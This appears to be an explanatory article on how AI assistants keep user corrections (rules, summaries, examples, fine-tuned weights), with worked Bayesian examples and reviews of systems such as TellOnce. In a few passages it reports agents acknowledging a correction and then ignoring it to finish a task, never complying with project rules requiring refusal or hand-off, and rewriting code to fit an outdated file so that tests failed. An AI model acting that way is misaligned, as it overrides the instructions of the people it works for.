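# How AI Assistants Store User Preferences: Rules, Summaries, Examples or Weights

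## What an assistant can keep of a user's correction

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A user who corrects the assistant on Monday and opens a new conversation on Tuesday therefore gets the same model, and the mistake comes back unless another part of the system has kept the correction. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a security analyst who teaches an agent (an assistant that uses tools and works through tasks in many steps) to check access policies first, and has to teach it again the next day.

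A correction is anything a user says or does to show that the assistant should have acted differently. It can be an instruction, a complaint or a silent edit to a draft. Persistent memory is the information about a user that a system keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later ones. Corrections are harder to keep than facts. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TellOnce* that a correction specifies how the agent should behave in future, and that some corrections hold everywhere while others hold only for one project or situation. For example, a user's home city is the same in every conversation, but a preference about emojis may apply to only one recipient.

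### One sentence and five ways to store it

Suppose the assistant drafts an email to the user's manager and ends it with a party-popper emoji. The user replies, "No emojis in emails to my boss." This example is adapted from *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), which trained models on single sentences of feedback. A designer could have the system keep any of the following.

| Form | What the system stores | How it affects the next email |
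|---|---|---|
| Verbatim sentence | "No emojis in emails to my boss." | The model reads the sentence and interprets it afresh |
| Scoped rule | Behaviour: leave out emojis. Applies to: emails. Condition: the recipient is the user's boss. Exceptions: none. | The system checks the condition, then shows the model the rule |
| Summary | "User dislikes emojis." | The model reads it as part of a general description of the user |
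| Example | The draft with the emoji, beside the user's version without it | The model sees the pair and imitates the change |
| Trained weights | Altered numbers, with no sentence to read | The altered model writes differently without a reminder |

The verbatim sentence and the scoped rule are both rules, meaning stored written instructions about what to do or avoid. The scoped rule has the fields that Zhou and colleagues' system extracts: behaviour, scope, conditions and exceptions. Filling them in takes some interpretation, such as deciding whether a chat message counts as an email, or whether the rule covers a message to the whole team with the boss in copy. With the verbatim sentence, those questions stay open until a case comes up. The summary drops both qualifiers, "emails" and "boss", so the questions no longer arise. The example preserves the full situation but not the reason, so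 a model that sees only the two drafts may conclude that the user objects to the cheerful tone or to that particular emoji.

Four of the five forms reach the model as text in its context window, the text it can take into account when it writes. This includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever else the system has loaded. The window has a limit, and filling it costs money and takes computing time. Stephan and colleagues add that once the prompt contains many pieces of feedback, it becomes hard to tell which of them apply. Systems with large memories therefore use retrieval, searching the store and loading only the entries that look relevant. A common method turns each entry and each new request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and loads the entries nearest to the request.

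Preferences stored in a model's weights take up no room in the context window. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on texts chosen to teach it something specific. After each example, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the wanted words more probable. An adapter uses fewer resources to do this for one person. The shared model stays fixed, and the system trains a small set of extra weights for that user. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a large grid of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are thin grids and are the only parts trained. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while thin grids of width 8 together hold about 65,500.

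*MAPLE* (2026), a proposal for the architecture of personal agents, compares storing a preference as text with storing it in an adapter, using the example of a user called Sarah who prefers code examples to prose. If the preference is stored as a line of text, Sarah can see it, correct it or delete it. Storing it in an adapter may feel more natural in use, but Sarah cannot see it there. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that memory in weights saves prompt space but is less transparent and harder to edit.

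### From noticing to applying

Storing a correction is only one stage of a longer process. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides that process into three operations. Formation turns events into candidate memories, evolution merges them into the existing store, and retrieval selects what the current task needs. Another survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), describes much the same loop as write, manage and read. For corrections, it helps to divide the process a little further, into noticing, writing, updating, retrieving and applying, because a correction can be lost at any of these steps.

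Noticing a correction is harder than it sounds. Vahdat and Vaezipoor give the example "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts", a correction that looks like an aside. Users also tend to comment on the assistant's work without mentioning its memory. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for agents, therefore handles explicit feedback, which a user directs at the memory, separately from implicit feedback, which the system infers from complaints about a task. The system then has to decide whether a complaint should apply beyond that task, as "No emojis in this one" should not.

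Once the system has decided to keep something, it writes an entry, which it may later have to update. *MindMemOS* chooses among adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing. Vahdat and Vaezipoor observe that corrections often come in chains, in which the user adjusts the same behaviour several times and only the final state counts. At this stage a system also consolidates its stored memories by merging, shortening or generalizing them. This can cause memory drift, in which an entry changes even though the user has not.

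Retrieval is particularly weak at finding corrections about form. A request like "write to Dana about the late invoice" has nothing in common with a note about emojis, so a search for similar meaning may well miss the note. Vahdat and Vaezipoor report this problem for formatting guidance in general. To apply the note, the system also has to know that Dana is the boss.

An assistant can have the right preference available and still fail at the last step, applying it. Zhou and colleagues built 19 tasks with 29 checks from real corrections that people gave coding agents. Across six models, agents without any stored rules satisfied 31.6% of the checks, and agents with the full set of rules in the context window satisfied only 55.0%. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used simulated users and preferences about how an assistant should communicate, also found that the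 model's default behavior was hard to override even when the right preference was available. Compliance, meaning whether the output follows a preference that applies, is therefore separate from storage and retrieval.

The designs differ in which stages of this cycle require the most work. A verbatim entry takes almost no work to write, but the system must interpret it when applying it. With a scoped rule or a summary, the system does that interpretation at the writing stage, and consolidation may then rework a summary repeatedly. An example depends heavily on retrieval, since the system must recognize that a new task resembles an old one. With trained weights, writing is a training run and there is no retrieval stage. Any of these designs can also use expiry dates, which take effect at the updating stage, and questions to the user, which can come before the system writes an entry or before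 it applies one.

### Why one correction fits several intentions

The user who said "boss" may want emojis kept out of emails to the boss and nowhere else. Or the user may want them out of all work email, or out of everything, and have mentioned the boss only because that was the draft on the screen. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows how to weigh these readings:

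P(intention | correction) ∝ P(correction | intention) × P(intention)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each intention before the user spoke. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that intention would have given this correction. Their product, rescaled so that the results add up to 1, is the posterior. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human feedback in this spirit, language among them: each is a choice that a person makes because it roughly serves what they want, and so each is evidence of what that is. With invented numbers, for illustration only:

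| Intention | Prior | Likelihood of saying "boss" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emojis to the boss | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| No emojis in any work email | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| No emojis anywhere | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The likelihoods decrease down the table because someone who wanted no emojis anywhere could have said so in a shorter, clearer sentence. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) explains this kind of reasoning with an example about cookies. If Alice says she ate some of them, Bob concludes that she did not eat all of them, because otherwise she would have said "all". When the likelihood comes from a model of the speaker, we can use the same formula to count what people leave unsaid as evidence.

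The assistant can use the posterior to decide whether to include an emoji in later messages. The user almost certainly does not want one in an email to the boss. The chance that an emoji is unwelcome is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 in an email to a colleague and 0.04 in a text to a friend. The summary "user dislikes emojis" sets the probability to 1 for all three kinds of message. It records the least likely of the three readings and omits the word that made that reading unlikely.

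Now suppose the user had said nothing and just deleted the emoji from the draft. People with any of the three intentions would have done the same, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior is the same as the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The deletion shows that the emoji was wrong in this email, but not how far the wish extends. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point about robots. A designer who tests a robot only on grass and dirt may write an objective that ignores lava. An objective that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so the robot has no reason to think that its designer is indifferent to lava. The paper concludes that a stated objective is only an observation about the intended one, and that a system should read it in the context in which the designer wrote it. For corrections, this is an argument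 for keeping the draft and the date with the user's sentence.

It also shows the practical advantage of keeping the original wording, which lets a system redo the inference when more evidence comes in. Suppose the user later leaves an emoji in an email to a colleague. Someone who objects only to emojis sent to the boss might do this with probability 0.9, and someone with either of the wider wishes with probability 0.1 (invented numbers again). The probability of "boss only" then rises from 0.80 to about 0.97. If the system holds only the summary, the new evidence contradicts it, and the system can either ignore the evidence or delete the entry and start sending emojis to the boss.

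The calculation's accuracy depends on its likelihoods, which depend on how people talk. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), a study of how people query databases in ordinary language, cites the principle of least collaborative effort: speakers begin with a minimal description and add detail only to clear up a misunderstanding. A user in a hurry may mention only the current case but mean something wider. If the likelihoods were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the posteriors would be about 0.63, 0.25 and 0.11, and the narrow reading would still be the most probable, but by a much smaller margin.

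Sumers and colleagues connect this with how far ahead the speaker is looking. In their model, a speaker who expects the listener to make H decisions gives the present case a weight of 1/H and the later cases the rest. When H = 1, the speaker says what to do now, and as H grows, describing what is valuable in general becomes more useful. A user who believes they are fixing one draft will therefore reveal less about their tastes than one who believes they are teaching an assistant for the coming year. Sumers and colleagues warn that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong conclusions, and they reduce this risk by having the listener infer H and the preference together.

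How well language models infer a user's preferences seems to depend on whether they have the user's words as evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended one of three flights to simulated users over five rounds. The only evidence of a user's preferences was which flight the user chose. A program that kept a probability for every possible set of preferences, and updated it exactly, reached 81% accuracy after the last round. The best of eight unmodified models, all from 2024 and 2025, reached 58%, and some did barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning one small model on the program's guesses raised its accuracy from 37% to 76%. A follow-up with the same models, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues,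 2026), again found the untuned version near chance, while the tuned version matched the exact program's recommendation 84% of the time.

Models do better with verbal instructions. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave recent models instructions that left something out. Without any examples, GPT filled the gap as the context suggested in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. Neither line of work tested a model rereading a months-old correction, but together they suggest that current models can use a stored sentence and that silent edits are harder to interpret.

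### What the user said, meant and would want now

"Preserving a preference" can mean keeping what the user said, keeping what the user meant at the time, or leading the assistant to do what the user would want now. A verbatim record does the first perfectly, and the second is the target of the calculation above. Suppose the user changes jobs, and the new boss fills every message with emojis. The old sentence is still an accurate quotation, and "no emojis to the boss" may still correctly describe what the user meant that day. The user's sentence doesn't settle whether they meant Dana or whoever holds Dana's position, and they may not have thought about it.

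Changes of this sort are common enough to matter. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six preferences before and after an experience they had planned. For 17.5% of the experiences that took place or were under way, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The ratings covered things like food, daily rhythms and work style, and no one was correcting an assistant, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how quickly a preference about emojis goes out of date.

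The user may also have had no settled preference to preserve. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews two decades of experiments in which equivalent ways of asking people what they prefer gave systematically different answers. In one, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players compared two bets. The first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but when they had to name a selling price for each, they priced the second higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had just chosen the first, 87% priced the second higher. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences on the spot, out of whatever the situation brings to mind, rather than reading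 them off a "master list".

If that holds for corrections, the table of intentions above is too simple. A user who has never thought about emojis in emails to colleagues has no answer for the system to discover, and the 0.16 for "any work email" is better read as the chance that the user would give that answer if asked. The answer would then depend on the form of the question. A user might say yes to "Should I avoid emojis at work?" but would have left the emoji in place when looking at an actual draft. Slovic takes a comparison for this from a critique of environmental surveys, in which he and his colleagues argued that survey designers should work as architects who build a defensible expression of value, not as archaeologists who uncover what is already there.

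It is unclear how far this argument extends. Slovic makes the claim for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical treatments. Whether to use an emoji in an email to a manager the user knows well is not that kind of choice. He also reports that the reversals eventually disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A user's preferences are probably firm where they have made the same correction many times. They are probably softer at the edges of the correction's scope, where no case has come up yet and where the stored forms differ most.

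### How to tell whether a design works

Five tests follow from this. The most obvious is whether the assistant follows the correction where it applies, so the next email to the boss should contain no emoji. The second is whether it leaves other messages alone, so a birthday message to a friend should still have its balloon emoji. Both tests are needed, because an assistant that strips emoji from everything passes the first, and one that stores nothing passes the second. Stephan and colleagues, who found that models tend to overgeneralize feedback placed in the prompt, use three sets of prompts to test where a model applies feedback: in-scope, unrelated, and near-scope. Near-scope prompts look related to the feedback but aren't covered by it. If the feedback is about how to answer specific Python coding questions, a near-scope prompt asks whether Python or Julia is more popular. For the emoji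 rule, it might ask for a note to the boss's assistant.

A design must also keep up with changes in what the user wants, including changes the user never announces, and handle conflicts, such as when the user has asked for warmer emails with plenty of emojis and the next email is to the boss. One remedy is a precedence order, a fixed ranking that determines which instruction the assistant follows. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, remind the agent that the user's current instructions take precedence over learned rules.

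The remaining test is whether the user can inspect the entry and undo it. Text has a clear advantage here. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, describes a summary page where users can correct or dismiss details. Memories in weights are difficult to audit and delete, according to the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026), which also recommends checking that an update has not spread unnoticed to unrelated contexts. But even an entry stored as readable text may not be fully removed. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied two agent systems that had saved claims to their notes after a first chat. Two turns of explicit memory editing lowered the rate of later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one system and from 36.5% to 30.9% in the other, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. A user who looked only at the agent's behaviour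 could easily think the entry was gone.

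## Storing corrections as written rules

A user can store a correction as a rule just by typing it. Chat assistants usually have a settings box for custom instructions, and the text in it enters the context window at the start of every conversation. Programmers do the same for coding agents with an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which sits in the project's folder and loads with each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such a file.

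Those sentences vary widely in how specific and checkable they are. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of such files. About 69% were explicit, 59% were both explicit and concrete enough to act on, and 44% met both criteria and also prescribed something that would show in the finished files. "Run the linter", for example, is a clear instruction to use a program that flags style errors, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. The 44% figure is probably too high, since the researchers put it at 28% in a sample they checked by hand.

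A structured rule records when an instruction applies and how to check that the agent followed it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who complains, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." A plain rule would tell the agent to remove temporary files before finishing. The structured version adds that the rule applies when the task may create files in the workspace, and that the check is to look for leftover files at the end.

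In both versions, the user can read, edit or delete the rules. A system that writes its own rules can also store the user's original sentence beside each one.

### How TellOnce writes and enforces a rule

Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, automates the whole process for coding agents without changing the model's weights. A language model first reads each user message by itself and flags it if it might contain a correction, leaning towards flagging it when unsure. The system looks at the recent conversation only after this step, to find out what words like "that" or "again" refer to.

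Next, the model identifies what the user rejected, what the user still accepts and what lasting requirement might follow, with exact quotations as support. The system checks this tentative reading against the user's words before changing anything. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" produces no stored rule, while the same request about "this project" produces a rule for that project. If the behaviour or the scope is still unclear, the system stores nothing.

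The system then reconciles the new requirement with its library of rules. It can keep, revise, replace or split an existing rule, or add a new one, and it attaches each exception to the rule that the exception modifies. If a user who once asked for concise answers now says "be detailed this time," the system leaves the library unchanged, but it changes the rule if the user says "from now on, be more detailed." It removes a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it.

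The system then compiles the rule into a check, a reusable procedure for deciding whether the agent complied. A small program can check a rule that applies everywhere without exception, such as a word limit. A rule that takes interpretation gets a written specification for a language model to apply. "No emojis in emails to my boss" would need a written specification because it has a condition. If the system can't build a reliable check for a clear rule, it still shows the rule to the agent as guidance, but it keeps ambiguous rules inactive.

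Before it activates a check, the system writes three to nine test cases in which the agent complies, violates the rule or does something the rule doesn't cover. A separate model call judges whether the check preserves the rule's meaning and labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. The system then runs the check on every case and, if there is any mismatch, sends it back for revision up to three times.

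In later tasks, the system selects the rules that apply, shows them to the agent and runs their checks before an action, after a file changes, or before the agent replies. For example, suppose the user has said, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." The agent then edits a file with a comment explaining that the code retries because an old proxy closes idle connections. If the agent keeps the retry but removes the explanation, the check fails and the system asks for a revision. A shorter comment that gives the same reason passes. If the system has no record of the earlier comment, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance. The system requests at most three revisions per user message, and the agent can appeal a judgment once with evidence.

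Zhou and colleagues also tested some of these steps separately. On 192 instructions with known correct handling, the system stored 113 of the 120 that should last and none of the 48 that concerned only the current task. It deferred all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. Building checks was harder. Of 31 rules, 19 could not be judged from what the system would be able to observe, and it correctly declined to build checks for those. Only 8 of the other 12 ended up with a check that passed all its test cases. Many corrections will therefore remain written guidance without a working check.

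### The gap between access and compliance

In the test described earlier, six models satisfied 31.6% of the checks with no rules and 55.0% with the full set of rules as text. The test also had three other conditions. The researchers took 32 long transcripts from about two months of one user's coding and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 of these into the test tasks and built the memory stores from the rest.

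Compliance was 42.5% when the agents used Mem0, a general memory system that retrieved up to five stored notes for each task. It was 54.0% when they received only the rules relevant to the task, about the same as when they received the full list of 29. With compiled rules, it reached 70.1%.

Zhou and colleagues call the shortfall the access–compliance gap. An agent sometimes acknowledged a correction, or repeated it in its plan, and then finished the task without following it. In other cases it recognized the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) found a similar gap with the policies of software projects. The best model complied with 63.8% of the policies when it worked in the project as it stood, and with 71.2% when the researchers gave it the policies together.

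It is hard to tell what caused the rise from 54.0% to 70.1%, because the compiled rules, unlike the plain ones, had explicit conditions and criteria and also came with a checker that applied those criteria to the agent's work. The exact percentages also depend on what this one user cared about.

### What the format adds and what checking adds

The main experiment used three simulated users, each with a hidden profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions. These users corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze each system's memory and ran new tasks without further corrections. They used two benchmarks: ClawArena, which has long scenarios in a changing workspace, and the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent's answer violated at least one preference, so lower is better. PGMem, which organizes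 memories in a graph, was the strongest rival system.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | All TellOnce rules as text | Selected rules as text | Selected rules with checks and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
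| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

Of the comparisons here, the one between PGMem and the full list of rules comes closest to measuring the effect of storage format. Switching from PGMem to the full list cut violations by 14 to 23 percentage points in four of the six settings and made little difference in the other two. The comparison is still rough, because the systems may have learned different things from the same users, and PGMem retrieved one passage while the other condition loaded the whole list.

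Selecting the relevant rules lowered the violation rate by another 1 to 5 points. Adding checks and repair then lowered it by 15 to 16 points on ClawArena with every model, but by less than 3 on MemoryArena, where the rules alone had already brought violations below 20%. The final repair of the reply contributed only 2 to 5 points of the ClawArena reduction, and the earlier steps contributed the rest.

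*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports on ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in an instruction file into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone. This comparison also suggests that checking accounts for a large part of what compiled rules achieve, at least where agents tend to neglect their instructions. A system could add the same kind of check to a preference stored in another form, as long as it could still state what the preference required.

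The size of TellOnce's advantage is uncertain, partly because the users were simulated. Compared with records from five real researchers, the simulator issued a correction at 95% of the moments when the researchers had, but its correction expressed the same underlying preference only 67% of the time. TellOnce also used extra model calls for learning and checking, and the experiment did not give the rival systems the same amount of computation. A rival with more calls for checking its own work might have closed part of the gap.

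Another concern is that the same model, GPT-6 Luna, ran the checks and scored the final answers. It scored them without seeing the results of the checks, but it could miss the same errors both times. Scores from a judge model can also be much too generous. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues with ten instructions at a time, in which the success rate was 0.657 when scored by a judge model and 0.213 when scored by a program.

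The experiment provides little evidence about preferences that keep changing. The researchers tested updates on 16 real corrections, and the system made the right kind of update to the right rule in 13. They did not follow users who changed their minds repeatedly over months.

### Rules worked out from examples

TellOnce depends on the user saying what was wrong. An earlier method, described in *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* (Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues, 2024), used finished texts instead. A large model drafted an email from its main points, compared the draft with the email the person had actually sent, and described the differences as rules. The researchers then trained a small model, which they called a preference agent, to predict such rules for a new task, and the large model followed them when writing.

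The tests used Enron emails, *New Yorker* articles and Amazon reviews. Human evaluators, who picked the text closest to the original, preferred the rule-guided version to the large model's unguided one 84.5% of the time. They also preferred it to the output of a small model trained directly on the person's texts 92.2% of the time, though only later work on rules and training can settle that comparison for current models. Comparing drafts with originals to derive the rules made little difference to the evaluators, who preferred the resulting text to text guided by rules from the originals alone only 52.0% of the time.

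This design gives up some of the advantages of written rules. The user can read the rules for a given email, but the small model generates them from its weights, so the user has no lasting list to edit. The experiment also measured resemblance to a writer's style, but a draft and a sent email may differ because of haste or facts the model didn't have. A rule that describes such a difference can record an accident as a preference.

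### How many rules a model can follow

A user who corrects an assistant for a year may build up hundreds of rules. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) presents IFScale, a benchmark that asks models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. Given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. The testing company Arize repeated the experiment in May 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that newer models included all 500 words, and that GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words when given 5,000.

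However, including a word is one of the easiest instructions to follow. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave models up to 12 constraints at once, drawn from 36 kinds, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5 was again the best model, but with seven constraints it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. Each added constraint lowered the success rate about twice as much for constraints on structure, which a model has to keep track of as it writes, as for those on words.

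Part of the difference comes from what the two tests count. Arize counted the share of instructions that a model followed, and by that measure missing 50 words out of 5,000 is an excellent result. Vasileva also counted how often a model followed every instruction. Failures turned out to be nearly independent of each other, so the chances multiply. If a model follows each of k rules with probability p, it follows all of them with probability

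p × p × … × p = pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 7, that is 0.48.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on writing essays under 10 to 160 rules, and the same arithmetic helps explain its results. Claude Sonnet 5 produced a faultless essay 93.8% of the time with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and never with 80. If the failures were independent, the first three figures would correspond to an average reliability per rule of about 99.4%, 98.6% and 96.5%, so a small drop in reliability on each rule would produce a large drop in faultless essays. The format of the rules (plain text, prose, a table or a formatted list) made no consistent difference.

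Every rule in these tests applied to the task, but most of a real user's rules won't apply to a given task. *LIFT* (2026) comes closer to this situation because each of its constraints covered one section of a document. Adding constraints to other sections lowered GPT-5.5's score on a given section by 1.5% per step and barely affected Kimi K3, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano lost 5.5%. Every leading model followed rules about the number of emojis almost perfectly, so the emoji example is an easy case.

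For a strong model, then, the number of rules that apply together probably matters more than the length of the list. This fits TellOnce's small gain from selecting rules. Selection can also miss rules that apply. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged the library from 47 rules to 497, their selector went from finding 93.3% of the applicable rules to finding 80.0%. A system that misses one applicable rule in five may do worse than one that loads the whole list.

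Rules can also conflict as they accumulate. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension between instructions explained an important part of the decline in instruction following as more were added. Vasileva's finding that failures were independent doesn't contradict this, because she had excluded combinations that no text could satisfy. Nobody screens a user's corrections this way, and the user may not notice that one made in June is hard to reconcile with one from March.

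Assistants follow rules less reliably as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested constraints from real conversations in simulated dialogues. Compliance fell even with a single constraint, and fell much more when several were added one after another, as corrections are. Kutomanov puts the loss over 50 turns at more than 11% for a single constraint and more than 40% for several. A rule that an assistant follows at the start of a session may need to be repeated or checked later.

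### What instruction files change

Instruction files are a real-world test of written rules, but the best-known studies measured whether the agent solved its task, not whether it followed the rules. Gloaguen and colleagues gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects. Instruction files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files written by models lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance, and increased costs by 23%.

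The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when no file did.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. In the near misses, Khatri found that the agents had usually lacked a skill, such as choosing the right design, and that nothing in the file would have helped. One file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes to run, and with it Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67. This result rests on a handful of tasks, but a correction should have this kind of effect, since it is meant to change how the agent works rather than make it more able. Gloaguen and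 colleagues recommend limiting these files to requirements the agent wouldn't otherwise know, and most corrections fit that description.

Voria and colleagues used 6,541 saved changes to study what agents had done in real projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they tended to follow any individual instruction either consistently or almost never. Small samples may exaggerate this split. The median instruction applied to only three changes, and about a quarter of instructions applied to just one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%.

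Compliance depends on the type of rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on the policies that open-source projects set for AI-written code. The agents partly complied with rules that added a step. Claude Code, for instance, disclosed its involvement 37% of the time and carried out the required verification 42% of the time. No agent complied with rules that required it to refuse the work or hand it off. Quoting the prohibition word for word raised refusals only for Codex with GPT-5.5, and only to 10%.

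These agents had a task to complete, and the rule required them to stop. Zhou and colleagues saw a milder form of this when agents put finishing the job ahead of the user's preference. An assistant can leave out an emoji without interrupting its task, but a correction like "ask me before you send anything" requires it to stop before it finishes. Storing that kind of correction more carefully may not be enough, and a check that can block the action is better suited to it.

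### Where literal rules fail

An assistant can also go wrong by following a rule. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which the instruction file was out of date. Claude Code and Codex CLI followed it in about 90% of their choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's tests then failed, although whoever wrote the file presumably wanted consistent, working code.

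The emoji rule can go wrong in the same way. If the user asks the assistant to forward a customer's message to the boss exactly as written, the assistant might strip out the customer's emojis, which follows the rule but alters a quotation. It might also end its own email with ":-)", which contains no emoji but annoys the user just as much.

Checks can make this worse, because repeated revision pushes the output towards whatever the check measures. To guard against this, TellOnce's compiler is not allowed to simplify a requirement to make it easier to verify. But if the rule is wrong, the check will be wrong too. In the test with 192 instructions, two judges agreed that the system had captured the behaviour, scope and timing faithfully in 105 of the 120 cases that should have produced a lasting rule. The agent may ignore a slightly wrong rule stored as plain text, but the system enforces that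 rule once a check is attached.

The other kind of failure comes from cases the user never considered, such as the email to the whole team with the boss copied. If the correction is stored as a verbatim sentence, the model may decide such a case differently each time. A structured rule is more consistent, but its consistency can be misleading, because a later reader who sees "none" in the exceptions field can't tell whether the user ruled exceptions out or just didn't mention any.

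TellOnce does not store a rule when it is unclear when the rule should apply, but this catches only the gaps that are visible at the time of the correction. The team email becomes a problem weeks later, when the rule is already active. A more accurate entry would be "none mentioned", so that the system could detect a case the user never decided.

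## Storing corrections as paraphrased summaries

A list of rules grows with every correction. Many memory systems instead keep a summary of the user's preferences, which a model writes in its own words and revises as new conversations come in. ChatGPT's memory works partly this way, and the system updates the summary in the background.

### How a conversation becomes a profile

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure. When a session ends, the model receives its current notes about the user and the whole conversation. It looks for places where the user asked for a different kind of response, works out what would have satisfied the request, and writes a complete new set of notes to replace the old one. Its instructions are to keep useful information and not to invent preferences. The notes go into the context window at the start of the next session,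 and before each reply a separate model call picks out those relevant to the current request.

Storing a correction as a paraphrased summary involves three operations. Extraction turns "Too long, just give me the main points" into "prefers short answers". Merging combines that with an existing note about bullet points. Rewriting then rephrases the profile to read as one text, which can change notes unrelated to the latest conversation.

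In Gallego's *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the model keeps its notes in files that it lists, opens and edits itself. It turns a criticism that one paragraph lacked synesthetic language (language that mixes the senses) into a "Key Principle" to prefer such language in general. Gallego reminds the model that "the aim is generalization, not focusing on concrete examples". This instruction suits a house style that applies to every text of a certain kind. But a model that followed it when storing "No emojis in emails to my boss" would drop the words "emails" and "boss", which limit where the rule applies.

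### What the paraphrase can lose

Suppose a user wrote in March, "Please never put emojis in emails to my boss. She's new and I don't know her sense of humour yet." A model might summarize this as "User prefers a professional tone without emojis." The summary sounds right, but it omits that the request applied only to emails to the boss, that it was a firm "never", why the user made it, and when.

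| Lost detail | In the user's message | What can go wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Emails to the boss | The assistant strips the emojis from a birthday message |
| Strength | "Never" | The assistant treats the ban as a mild taste and drops it when the user asks for a warmer email |
| Reason | The boss is new and her humour is unknown | The assistant adds a joke, which carries the same risk as an emoji |
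| Date | March | The assistant can't tell whether a conflicting note is older or newer |

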